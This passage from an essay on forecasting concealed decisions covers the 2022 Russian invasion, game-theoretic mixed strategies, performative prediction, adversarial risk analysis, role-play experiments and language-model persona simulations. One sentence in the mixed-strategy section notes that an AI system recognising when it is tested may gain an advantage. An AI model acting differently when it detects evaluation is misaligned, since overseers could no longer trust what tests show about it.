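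The definition of "invasion" matters even more. On 11 February, forecasters on Metaculus gave only an 8 percent chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv in 2022. The next day they put the chance of an invasion of Ukrainian territory at 65 percent. Most of them evidently had in mind a much smaller invasion than the one that happened two weeks later.

De Neufville told 80,000 Hours that in January he had thought an invasion unlikely because it made no sense, which he later recognised as mirror-imaging. Graubard's advantage was a theory of what each side wanted and what it would give up to get it. He used it to judge which news mattered, so he lowered his forecast while Russia and the United States negotiated in January and raised it when the talks failed. Near the end he was working on the question eight or nine hours a day. De Neufville still thought 99 percent was too high, because forecasters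 cannot rule out everything they have not thought of.

### Right about the invasion, wrong about the war

Many of those who foresaw the invasion expected Ukraine to collapse. American officials thought Kyiv could easily fall, and Ukraine's security council secretary recalls hearing that Russia would conquer the country in four to five days. The head of US military intelligence later admitted that he had wrongly questioned Ukraine's will to fight. On the first day of the war, forecasters on Metaculus gave Russia as much as a 90 percent chance of taking Kyiv by 1 April, but Russia never took the city. In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, O'Brien argues that the experts' certainty was as remarkable as their error, and that their pessimism about Ukraine had discouraged governments from arming it.

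Some analysts were right about one part of the invasion and wrong about another. The military strategist Edward Luttwak argued that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine, so Putin would not try. The commentator Richard Hanania put an invasion at 65 percent on 2 February, well above the Metaculus crowd forecast, but expected little resistance. Lee correctly expected a large ground offensive, but thought it would probably stay mostly east of the Dnieper river and avoid cities.

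Few commentators predicted both the invasion and the strength of Ukraine's resistance. About one in four would have done so if the two judgments had been independent coin tosses, but they are related. Forecasters who expect an easy victory also expect low losses and more readily believe that a leader will accept them, while those who expect a hard war reason that the leader will avoid it. Both groups assumed that Putin saw the war as they did, so anyone who shared his mistaken expectation of an easy victory had an advantage in predicting that he would invade.

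This link does not explain all the failures. In the cost-based forecasts that Driedger and Polianskii reviewed, analysts relied more on sanctions and the burden of occupation than on a Russian defeat, and they did not expect Ukraine to stop an advance on Kyiv. The American agencies knew that the Russians expected to reach Kyiv within days, which was enough to predict an invasion whether or not the Russians were right. But the agencies largely agreed with that expectation, so it is unclear whether they would have issued such firm warnings if they had foreseen how well Ukraine would fight.

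### How much one case can show

The invasion is a single event, so it gives little reason to prefer Metaculus's 89 percent to Insight Prediction's 78 percent. It is more useful for comparing people who strongly disagreed. Someone who said 95 percent gave the invasion 19 times the probability of someone who said 5 percent, but one equally confident mistake on another question would cancel that advantage. US intelligence had made such a mistake about Iraq's weapons two decades earlier, and sceptics of the 2022 warnings often cited its record. They were wrong about Ukraine, but not foolish to consider past errors.

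Hindsight also distorts the comparison. People remember the commentators who were right, and officials whose warnings came true have good reason to describe their evidence as clear. If Putin had withdrawn his troops in late February, the same blood supplies and battle plans would now look like part of a successful bluff, and Burkhard's remark about what Russia would lose by conquering Ukraine would look shrewd. Russia had also massed troops near Ukraine in April 2021, and anyone who had predicted an imminent invasion then would have been wrong.

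Russia's attack on Ukraine did not lead most American scholars to expect a Chinese attack on Taiwan. William & Mary's *Does Ukraine Offer Lessons for Taiwan?* reports that when the same survey project asked about Taiwan immediately after the invasion, more than 70 percent expected China not to use force in the coming year, about the same share as before. China did not attack. A forecaster who had learned from Ukraine only to trust warnings and distrust arguments about costs might have expected an attack, even though invading Taiwan would also be very costly.

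## When the actor responds to being predicted

A leader who learns what others expect may act differently because of it, whereas a hydrologist's forecast does not change the height of the river. An attacker who wants surprise will avoid any pattern that a defender could learn.

### Why an attacker may choose at random

Suppose an attacker can strike one of two sites, one worth 3 and the other worth 1, and a defender can guard only one. If the attacker strikes an unguarded site, the attacker gains its value and the defender loses the same amount. A strike on a guarded site gains nothing. Neither side sees the other's choice beforehand. If the defender always guarded the richer site, the attacker would always strike the poorer one, and the defender would then want to move the guard. Every other fixed plan fails in the same way. In equilibrium, each side chooses at random with particular probabilities,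 which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

If the defender guards the richer site with probability q, a strike there gains 3(1 − q) on average and a strike on the poorer site gains q. The defender limits its losses by making these gains equal, so it sets q to 3/4. If the attacker strikes the richer site with probability p, the defender loses 1 − p on average by guarding that site and 3p by guarding the poorer one. These losses are equal when p is 1/4, so the attacker strikes the poorer site three-quarters of the time.

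A forecaster who has worked this out will give the poorer site a 75 percent chance of being attacked every time. That forecaster will name the right site in 75 percent of cases, with an expected Brier score of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and nobody without inside knowledge can expect to do better on either measure. Someone who assumes that attackers go for the most valuable target will be wrong three times in four. Raising the richer site's value from 3 to 9 cuts the chance of a strike there to one in ten, because the defender guards it more. If the sites are equally valuable, the forecaster can expect to name the right one only half the time. *Local Defense of Targets of Equal Value* (Belzer, Dresher and Helmer-Hirschberg, 1949), a RAND study, analyses attack and defence under similar assumptions, with each side knowing the other's capacities but not its choice.

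An attacker that departs from these odds risks gaining less. If it struck the poorer site nine times in ten and the defender noticed, the defender would guard only that site, and the attacker's average gain would fall from 0.75 to 0.3. An attacker that could see where the guard was would always strike the other site. An AI system that recognises when it is being tested may have a similar advantage.

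Few leaders decide at random, but a decision will look random to outsiders if it depends on details they cannot see, such as which adviser spoke last. The game fits the choice of where and when to attack better than the decision to go to war, which usually depends on more than surprise.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern described the underlying problem in 1928, using Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* recounts how Moriarty sees Holmes leave London on the Dover train and hires a special train to follow him. Holmes can stay on to Dover or get off at an earlier station, and each man's best choice depends on what he thinks the other expects. Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann later solved this as a game. Under their assumed payoffs, Holmes should get off early 60 percent of the time and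 Moriarty should go to Dover 60 percent of the time. If both do so, Moriarty will catch Holmes 48 percent of the time.

### When a published forecast changes the odds

A forecaster can also change the actor's choice by publishing a prediction. Suppose a government has an 80 percent chance of attacking if nobody expects it to, and each ten points of published probability lead its neighbours to take precautions that lower that chance by six points. The probability of an attack is then 0.8 − 0.6f, where f is the published forecast. Alternatively, the neighbours might do nothing until the forecast passes 50 percent, then take precautions that cut the chance from 80 to 10 percent.

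| Published forecast | Chance of attack, gradual response | Chance of attack, threshold response |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 62% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 44% | 10% |
| 80% | 32% | 10% |
| 100% | 20% | 10% |

With the gradual response, a forecast of 50 percent is self-consistent, because publishing it makes it correct. A forecaster who began with 80 percent and kept correcting the figure would publish 32, then 61, then 44, and eventually settle at 50. With the threshold response, no published forecast is right, because any forecast up to 50 percent is too low and any forecast above 50 percent is too high.

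Morgenstern thought such effects made accurate economic forecasts generally impossible (Perdomo 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). In 1936, the sociologist Robert Merton listed published predictions among the sources of unanticipated outcomes (Mica 2015, *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*). Grunberg and Modigliani (1954, *The Predictability of Social Events*) and, in the same year, Herbert Simon gave the first general answer to Morgenstern by proving that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it. For a yes-or-no event, the argument is simple if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the probability. A forecast of 0 percent cannot be too high and a forecast of 100 percent cannot be too low, so some forecast in that range must be exactly right. This argument does not apply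 to the threshold response, because the probability jumps. Jordan (1980, *On the predictability of economic events*) later found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

Machine-learning researchers took up the problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020), whose title became the name for forecasts that influence what they predict. Perdomo has since proved that forecasters can always find calibrated forecasts for such settings, if necessary by randomising. In the threshold example, a forecaster could publish 50 percent in four cases out of seven and 51 percent in the other three. Attacks would follow in 80 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, or 50 percent overall. Anyone who treated the two figures as the same would find the forecasts almost perfectly calibrated but could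 not use them to tell which cases were dangerous. Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes. The method also learns from many repeated cases, which a forecaster of one leader's decision does not have.

More than one forecast may be self-consistent. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper forecasting a bank run, where forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each prove correct once published. A newspaper that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer 10 percent to 90, even though the difference would matter to its readers.

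### Spring 2021: deterrence or a successful bluff?

The build-up of March and April 2021 ended without an invasion. On 13 April President Biden telephoned Putin, urged Russia to de-escalate and proposed a summit (DW, *Biden and Putin talk Ukraine, possible meeting*, 2021). Nine days later Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced that the troops would return to their bases. This looked like successful deterrence. Before Shoigu's announcement, Zevelev had written in *The Russian Military Buildup on Ukraine's Border* (2021) that the conflict could have become a full-scale regional war, and that tensions began to ease after the call.

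But a bluffer who had got what he wanted would also have pulled back after the call, so the withdrawal hardly helps to show whether Putin was deterred or had been bluffing. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) judged that he had come out ahead by winning an invitation to a summit. In CSIS's *The Russian and Ukrainian Spring 2021 War Scare* (2021), Mykola Bielieskov argues that Moscow was mainly warning the new administration not to bring Ukraine closer to NATO or help it retake the occupied Donbas. During the crisis, Washington considered giving Ukraine an extra $100 million in military aid but decided against it.

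Evidence from before the withdrawal favours the bluff. Lee (2021), in *Russia’s Coercive Diplomacy*, reports that US intelligence considered a large invasion unlikely because Russia had not brought up the necessary spare parts, field hospitals and ammunition. The withdrawal was also smaller than the announcement suggested. Two weeks later, American officials said that only a few thousand troops had left and about 80,000 were still near the border. Rocket launchers and ballistic missile systems from an army based further east stayed at a training area near Ukraine. Bielieskov points out that Russia had kept almost 87,000 troops in the region before the build-up, so many of those who remained had already been there.

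The invasion ten months later does not show what Putin intended in April. He may have postponed an attack, rehearsed one, or decided to invade only afterwards. But how observers explained April mattered for their next forecast. They had reason to expect a firm warning to work again if they believed Biden's call had prevented a war, or to expect another bluff if they believed Putin had been bluffing, and either forecast would have been wrong in February 2022.

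### The intelligence disclosures of 2021–22

During the second build-up, the American and British governments made public much of what they knew about Russia's plans. *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022) describes the campaign. In early November 2021 the CIA director, William Burns, went to Moscow and privately told Putin that Washington understood what Russia was preparing. Public statements that winter relied at first on satellite images and general assessments. In January and February officials made more specific claims, including that Russia planned to install a new government in Kyiv and stage a pretext for war. On 25 January the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, told Parliament that the disclosures were meant to help achieve "credible deterrence".

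Before the invasion, some observers wondered whether this was working. New Lines Magazine's *Did Biden Stave Off Another Russian Assault on Ukraine* discussed the sanctions Washington had prepared and the intelligence it had shared with allies. Russia invaded anyway, but the disclosures may have disrupted or delayed its plans, and Dylan and Maguire think future historians may be able to tell from Russian sources. They also ask whether Putin could have backed down without losing face once his plans were public. If he could not, the warnings may have made an attack more likely rather than less.

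Four days before the invasion, Biden gave an aim besides deterrence, saying the disclosures were meant to remove any reason Russia might give for attacking. Earlier, the State Department had said that Russia was considering a faked video as a pretext, and a reporter had objected that it offered no evidence. Such a warning is hard to check because, if the video never appears, Russia may have dropped the plan when it was exposed, or there may have been no plan.

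Publishing the evidence behind a forecast can also make later forecasts worse. In 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament. Moscow changed its codes, and for the next two decades Britain could read far fewer high-grade Soviet diplomatic messages. Once American officials had explained in 2021 that missing field hospitals made an invasion unlikely, anyone planning a future bluff knew to include field hospitals. A similar problem occurs in machine learning when someone changes a model's input as little as possible to get a different result. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats this as a form of performative prediction.

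### Scoring a warning that may have prevented its event

In 1961 Britain sent troops to newly independent Kuwait because its intelligence services believed an Iraqi attack was imminent. No attack came. Dylan and Maguire cite this as an example of a warning that looked wrong because Britain acted on it, although Iraq may never have planned to attack. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that epidemic forecasts can also look badly wrong in hindsight because governments acted on them.

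Suppose analysts forecast an 80 percent chance of attack, their government responds, and no attack follows. Scored as an ordinary forecast, the warning gets a Brier score of 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50 percent forecast would get. But if the 80 percent was the chance of attack without a response, the outcome is only weak evidence of whether the forecast was accurate.

Ordinary scoring can even reward analysts for withholding a warning. In the threshold example, analysts who publish 80 percent trigger the response and reduce the chance of an attack to 10 percent, for an expected Brier score of 0.58 (lower is better). If they publish 50 percent, nobody responds and the chance stays at 80 percent, but their expected score is 0.25, the best available. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not self-consistent, even where a self-consistent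 forecast exists. Suppose a warning frightens both sides, so that the probability of war is 0.2 + 0.5f, where f is the published forecast. The self-consistent forecast is 40 percent, with an expected score of 0.24. Publishing 0 gives a better expected score of 0.20, even though the forecaster knows that the chance of war is then 20 percent.

A government that reliably prevents attacks weakens analysts' incentive to study them. *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention* (Nieto-Barthaburu, 2026) models forecasters who pay for private information about an outcome that a policymaker is trying to stabilise. If a central bank can hold inflation near 2 percent, a forecaster can predict 2 percent without studying the economy. If deterrence nearly always worked, an analyst could score well by always forecasting peace, but the government would still need someone to tell it when deterrence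 was necessary.

### Conditional forecasts, private forecasts and records

The most direct remedy is to give a separate forecast for each possible response. In the threshold example, the analysts would say 80 percent if the government does nothing and 10 percent if it responds, and both figures remain correct after the government has read them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that this works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the response it specifies. In early 2022, the forecast would have had to specify whether the warning was public, as well as any sanctions or arms deliveries, because the publicity itself may have influenced Putin.

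Observers can score only the forecast for the response that the government chose, which gives analysts a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the chance of an attack is 30 percent without a response and 10 percent with one, and the government responds only if analysts put the chance without a response above 50 percent. If analysts report both chances honestly, the government doesn't respond, and their expected Brier score is 0.21 (lower is better). If they instead claim that the chance without a response is 80 percent, the government responds, so the false 80 percent is never tested. Only their accurate 10 percent forecast is scored, and their expected score improves to 0.09.

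Boeken and colleagues discuss a correction that gives more weight to scores when the response was unlikely. If a government ignored one warning in ten at random, the scores on those warnings would be multiplied by ten. This might suit routine inspections, but no government will leave a border undefended to test its analysts. A government could instead reward analysts according to how well its decision turns out. That discourages needless alarms, but forecasts that lead to the same decision earn the same reward, so it does not ensure accurate probabilities.

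Forecasters can avoid influencing the event by keeping their forecasts private. A group outside government could seal dated forecasts and open them later to measure its skill without warning anyone. A forecast kept from the public can still influence the event if officials act on it or, like Burns, take the warning to the actor. Forecasts for the next few days are a compromise, since a response may not have time to change the outcome. Some forecasters used short horizons for this reason during the Covid-19 pandemic.

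Whichever method analysts use, they need to record the forecast before anyone responds, and then who received it, what they did and when. For Russia's buildup near Ukraine in April 2021, the record would include the estimated chance of an invasion before Biden's call to Putin, the offer of a summit, and the number of troops still near the border in May. Many such records could help show whether responses work, but simply comparing how often attacks occur with and without a response would mislead, because governments respond most often to the most serious threats. Suppose a response halves the risk, and a government responds to threats with an 80 percent chance of attack but ignores those with a 20 percent chance. Attacks will then follow 40 percent of the warnings it acts on and 20 percent of those it ignores, so responding will appear to double the risk. Analysts can reduce this error by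 comparing only cases that had similar forecasts before the government decided what to do.

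## Modelling and role-playing the actor's decision

To make a conditional forecast, an analyst has to estimate what a leader would do if, say, a neighbour mobilised its army. One way is to calculate which option would look best to the leader, and another is to ask people to act out the situation.

### Adversarial risk analysis

A forecaster who knew exactly what an actor wanted and believed could often work out which option it would prefer. Adversarial risk analysis, or ARA, adapts this calculation to an actor whose aims and beliefs are hidden. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020), the analyst states probabilities for the opponent's values, capabilities and beliefs, and for the kind of strategic reasoning it uses. The basic calculation has four steps:

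1. List the actor's options and the possible outcomes of each.
2. Choose probability distributions for how much the actor values each outcome and how likely the actor thinks it is.
3. Draw one set of values and beliefs at random, and find the option that would be best on average for an actor who held them.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of draws in which an option comes out best is the forecast probability that the actor will choose it.

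Suppose a leader will attack if they believe the chance of success is above 50 percent. An analyst who puts that chance at 30 percent and assumes that the leader agrees, which is mirror-imaging, will predict no attack. A second analyst also puts the chance at 30 percent but does not know what the leader believes, and so treats every belief from 20 to 90 percent as equally likely. Forty of those 70 percentage points lie above 50, so this analyst gives an attack a 57 percent chance.

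The 50 percent threshold depends on the leader's values:

threshold = (value of not attacking − value of failure) ÷ (value of success − value of failure)

The leader in the earlier example, who weighed a quick victory against a long war, had a threshold of two-thirds. With the same spread of beliefs, the chance of an attack would be 33 percent. The analyst may be unsure of the threshold too. If all values between 30 and 70 percent are equally likely, the forecast stays at 57 percent because the errors in each direction cancel out. If the range is instead 50 to 90 percent, the forecast falls to 29 percent.

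What the leader expects may also depend on what the other side does. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) gives the general formula for the value of an option a to the actor:

Ψ(a) = Σ_d P(d) Σ_s P(s | d, a) U(d, a, s)

Here d is the defender's action, s is the outcome and U is the value the actor places on the result. The probabilities P are the actor's own, and the analyst draws them and U at random. Suppose the leader, whose threshold is again 50 percent, thinks an attack has an 80 percent chance of success if the neighbour is unprepared and a 20 percent chance if it is prepared. The leader will attack only if he or she thinks the neighbour is less than 50 percent likely to be prepared. An analyst with no idea what the leader believes might treat every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, and would then forecast a 50 percent chance of attack. If the neighbour mobilises so openly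 that the leader cannot doubt it, the forecast falls to zero. The leader may also consider what the neighbour expects, as Holmes and Moriarty did, and the analyst must decide how many rounds of such reasoning to include.

The forecast depends on the distributions the analyst chooses. If the second analyst had spread the leader's belief between 10 and 70 percent, the forecast would have been 33 percent, and a range of 30 to 90 percent would have given 67. Analysts can't look up the right range, but they can show which evidence would change it. In 2021, American intelligence that the Russians expected to take Kyiv in 72 hours was evidence about that belief. An analyst who concluded from it that Moscow put its chances somewhere between 60 and 90 percent would have found that attacking was the best choice in every draw, whatever the analyst thought of Russia's real chances.

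### A test of the method

Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, tested a simple version of adversarial risk analysis on 96 people in Spain in April 2019. They asked about three decisions in the next 30 days: whether Theresa May, then Britain's prime minister, would call an election, whether Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a cannabis-based drink, and whether Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court tennis competition. Participants first estimated the probability of each decision directly. They then estimated the lowest chance of success at which the decision-maker would act, and the actual chance of success.

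The researchers used four rules to combine these two estimates. The table applies each rule to a participant who thinks that May would need a 60 percent chance of winning and that she has a 40 percent chance.

| Rule | Chance that May calls an election | Accuracy compared with direct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| She acts only if her chance is high enough | 0% | Worse |
| ARA, allowing for error in both estimates | 0–50%, depending on the participant's knowledge | Better |
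| Ratio: 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6) | 40% | Better |
| Logit: e^0.4 ÷ (e^0.4 + e^0.6) | 45% | Better |

The strict rule performed badly because it turns a small error about the actor into complete confidence in the wrong answer. The other three rules improved on direct forecasts, but about half of their Brier scores were still worse than 0.25, the score for a 50 percent forecast.

Much of the improvement may have come from making people less confident. The logit rule, for instance, cannot produce a forecast below 27 or above 73 percent. Gomez and colleagues observed that the rules tended to help the worst forecasters and harm the best. To test whether thinking about the actor's decision helped, one would also need to pull the direct forecasts towards 50 percent by a similar amount and compare the results.

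Some of the evidence is more encouraging. Almost two-thirds of participants had given at least one direct forecast that contradicted their later estimates, for example by calling an election unlikely and then rating May's chances of winning as better than she needed to call one. When participants chose to revise a direct forecast after the exercise, their Brier scores improved by 0.05 on average. But all 288 forecasts concerned the same three events, so one different outcome could have changed the ranking. The test also left out what is probably ARA's main advantage, which is modelling the actor's own beliefs. Participants estimated how likely they thought May was to win, but her decision depended on how likely she thought it was.

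### Acting out a conflict

Simulated interaction is a form of role-playing in which each participant plays one of the people or groups in a conflict. In the late 1990s, executives at the New Zealand company Contact Energy role-played the managers of competing electricity generators. They found the resulting behaviour so implausible that they ignored it, but a manager later said the exercise had "already foretold the future".

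The forecasting researcher Kesten Green told this story in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), which compared role-playing with other methods on real conflicts. Role-players, mostly students, read a description of their role and the situation, put on name badges and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time, often after about an hour. Their decision was the forecast. Other students, and game theorists whom Green recruited by email, read about the same conflict and chose the most likely decision from a list.

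*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts, bringing the total to eight. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgment | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players seek a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
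| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company resists a takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's managers disagree over new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute river water, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

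Simulated interaction was the most accurate method for every conflict. Its most common forecast was right in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. When Green asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate they expected the forecasts to be, their median guesses were 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for student role-players.

Green attributes role-playing's advantage to its greater realism. Someone predicting alone has to imagine how each side will respond to the other, perhaps over several exchanges, while role-players produce the responses as they go. Another conflict from the 2002 study fits this explanation. A drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products, and nobody in the role-play represented its consumers. Game theorists were right 84 percent of the time, role-players 76 percent and students using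 their own judgment 34 percent. Green later left this case out because it involved no interaction between the parties. Including it changes the averages to 37 percent for game theorists and 63 percent for role-playing.

A less laborious method is to ask experts for similar past conflicts. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) proposes a procedure in which experts list analogies, rate how similar each is to the current conflict, and match each one's outcome to one of the possible decisions. An administrator then derives the forecast from these answers, so the experts cannot simply pick the precedent that supports their own view. On eight conflicts, such forecasts were right 46 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for experts who used unaided judgment. The structured forecasts were right 60 percent of the time when the experts could think of at least two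 analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. An expert with two good analogies still has a very small reference class, so the method may work partly by identifying people who know the subject.

### How much the role-playing experiments show

Role-playing was more accurate than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two were equally accurate, that would happen about once in 256 times, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. The size of the advantage is much less certain, because eight conflicts is a small sample, even though they produced 105 simulated forecasts. Only the water dispute was between governments, and it was also where the game theorists came closest to matching the role-players' accuracy.

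Participants chose from lists of three to six decisions, and the researchers had written all but two of the lists after the conflict was over. A forecaster facing a live crisis has to write the list without knowing the outcome, and may leave out what the leader eventually does. For three of the eight conflicts, most of the independent raters Green recruited thought no option completely matched the actual decision.

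Participants who recognised a conflict could have remembered its outcome, but this does not seem to have affected the results much. The researchers disguised most of the cases, and no participant recognised the three that Green added in 2005. In the earlier study, Green excluded a game theorist who recognised the artists' dispute. One role-player recognised the steel company but did not remember what it had decided.

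The comparison with game theory is weaker than the one with students' judgment. Green first wrote to 558 addresses, but only 21 game theorists sent usable answers, and they spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. They apparently did not build formal models. Five students who had taken game theory courses rated how far each explanation applied game theory, and the average rating was 2.2 out of 10. Green therefore tested the opinions of game theorists more than game theory itself, though the game theorists were free to build models.

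The researchers also had a stake in the result. J. Scott Armstrong, who had long argued for role-playing, supplied much of the data. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), he disclosed that, with an editor's permission, he had told Green in advance that the *International Journal of Forecasting* would accept the first paper if Green responded reasonably to reviewers' substantive concerns. Armstrong had expected reviewers to reject it because it challenged established beliefs. He called on believers in game theory to repeat the experiments, but in 2005 Green found no comparable studies other than his own and Armstrong's. Almost two decades later, Gomez and colleagues still cited Green's papers as the evidence for role-playing.

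A more serious problem for forecasting hidden choices is that the role-players' information came partly from people involved in the real disputes. Green interviewed the three main people in the pay-grade dispute, who commented on drafts of the description, and the chief negotiators in the nurses' strike also helped. A forecaster trying to predict an invasion has no such help, and a role description that gets the leader's aims wrong will probably produce the wrong decision.

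One remedy is to combine role-playing with ARA by writing several versions of the role. Suppose ten groups simulate a crisis with a leader who expects an easy victory, and eight of them attack. Another ten simulate it with a leader who expects a hard war, and only one of them attacks. A forecaster who thinks the two versions equally likely would put the chance of an attack at 45 percent, and could revise that estimate as evidence about the leader's expectations arrived.

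### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has built computer models of political bargaining since the 1980s. Experts list everyone with influence over a decision and estimate on numerical scales what outcome each wants, how much each cares and how much power each has. The program then simulates rounds in which the participants make proposals, put pressure on one another and shift their positions. The forecast is the outcome they settle on.

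Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst whom the Hoover Institution quotes, said the agency tested Bueno de Mesquita's model on "scores of issues" before the outcomes were known and found it accurate 90 percent of the time. The Carnegie Council's *The Predictioneers Game* credits Bueno de Mesquita with predicting the Tiananmen Square massacre, the Persian Gulf War and who would succeed Leonid Brezhnev as Soviet leader.

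A 90 percent success rate means little without the success rates of other methods, such as always predicting no change, on the same issues. In talks about a book on the method, Bueno de Mesquita predicted that Iran would not develop a nuclear weapon and that Colombia and Venezuela would not go to war, but a forecaster with no model might have predicted the same. A list of successes is also weak evidence without a list of failures. Critics have complained that he did not explain in those talks how the model worked.

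It is also difficult to separate the model's contribution from that of the experts who supply its inputs. Suppose three groups are deciding how severe a set of sanctions should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. A simple forecast weights each group's position by its power multiplied by how much it cares.

| Group | Preferred severity | Power | How much it cares | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's office | 80 | 50 | 0.4 | 20 |
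| Army | 20 | 30 | 1.0 | 30 |
| Finance ministry | 50 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |

The weighted average is 45. If the sanctions turn out close to 45, most of the credit belongs to the experts who knew what each group wanted. A simulation of bargaining is useful only to the extent that it predicts more accurately than this average.

In *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis* (2011), Bueno de Mesquita calls expert knowledge "the sensible starting place" and presents modelling as a complement to it. This approach seems reasonable for a coalition or a legislature whose members have known positions. But if one leader decides alone and hides what he or she wants, the model's most important input is what the forecaster is trying to find out.

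### Language models in the role of decision makers

Role-playing needs a group of people for each forecast, but an AI language model can play all the parts hundreds of times at little expense. Researchers have tested such simulations most directly on the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates and announces its decisions on a regular schedule.

Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, used language models to build personas simulating 17 committee members, each with a biography and access to the member's past statements. Before each meeting, the researchers gave the personas the current inflation, unemployment and interest rates and asked them 30 questions about monetary policy. They measured how strongly the answers favoured high rates and used the average to predict whether the committee would raise, hold or cut its rate. The table compares several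 methods over 32 meetings from 2022 to 2025.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always predict no change | 47% |
| Ask each persona how it would vote | 53% |
| Use the personas' average answers | 69% |
| Repeat the previous decision | 78% |

The personas' answers contained some information, but less than the committee's previous decision did. Predicting a repeat of that decision is wrong whenever policy changes direction. The persona method was right at two of the seven meetings where this happened, and it predicted none of the six cuts. The language model's training data ended in late 2023, so the data may have contained some of the outcomes. At later meetings, the method was no better than always predicting no change.

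*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher accuracy. Its simulated committee debated, voted and got 15 of 16 decisions right in 2023 and 2024. Repeating the previous decision each time would have got 12 right. The simulation also received the odds of each decision implied by market prices, which may explain much of its success, and the underlying model may have seen some of the outcomes in training.

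Central bankers also usually try to prepare markets for their decisions, whereas a leader planning a surprise attack tries to hide them. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025) uses personas based on members' Twitter posts to predict how they will vote, but legislators, too, often announce their views, and their party is usually a good predictor of their vote.

For foreign policy, much of the evidence compares language models with people in experiments. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeated three published experiments with simulated participants. One tested whether people take more risks when a choice is framed as lives lost instead of lives saved, and another whether they think less of a proposal when an adversary makes it. The simulated and human results agreed in all three experiments on individuals and pointed in the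 same direction in five of six comparisons between groups. Such simulations could help researchers choose which experiments to run. But knowing that people on average take more risks to avoid losses is not enough to predict whether a particular leader will gamble. The original results were also public before the language model came out, so they may have been in its training data.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares six language models with human participants in geopolitical scenarios that unfold over several rounds. Most of the models escalated between the first and second rounds much as the humans did, but nearly all matched human choices less well in later rounds. This is a problem for simulating interaction, because each side has to respond realistically to what has already happened.

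A detailed biography also does not guarantee an accurate simulation. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tests simulations of ordinary people built from extensive data on their earlier answers. The simulations' accuracy on individual responses was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers, and was not significantly better than that of simulations given only demographic details. A persona of a president might similarly behave like a typical politician of the same age and country, even if it sounds like the president.

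The choice of language model also affects the result. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) finds that some models recommend much more escalation than others, and that models often recommend less escalation for Russia and China than for the United States and Britain. If a forecaster used one of these models to play a Russian leader, the simulated leader might be too cautious. Running the simulation a thousand times would not correct this. If the simulated leader attacked in 800 runs, the model's attack rate would be 80%, but the real leader's chance of attacking could be very different.

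Language models can produce plausible decisions, but there is little evidence so far that simulating a leader with one predicts that leader's hidden choices. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 research records published since 2018 and found only 12 papers that evaluated AI on foreign-policy tasks. They point out that the right answer is often unclear, because states misrepresent their preferences and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

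Both studies of the interest-rate committee used language models from 2024. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable and may do better, but their training data also covers more past decisions, which makes it harder to test them on history. Researchers could avoid this problem by recording the simulated decision before the real one is made, and comparing it with the base rate, a repeat of the actor's last decision, and the same model's forecast made without role-play.

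## How accurate analysts, forecasting crowds and prediction markets have been

### Canada's intelligence forecasts

Intelligence agencies rarely score their own forecasts. One exception is the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes for senior officials across the government. Between March 2005 and December 2011, its 15 analysts attached numerical probabilities to most of the forecasts in the internal versions of their reports. Mandel and Barnes took 1,514 forecasts from these reports, and two experts from outside the division judged what had happened.

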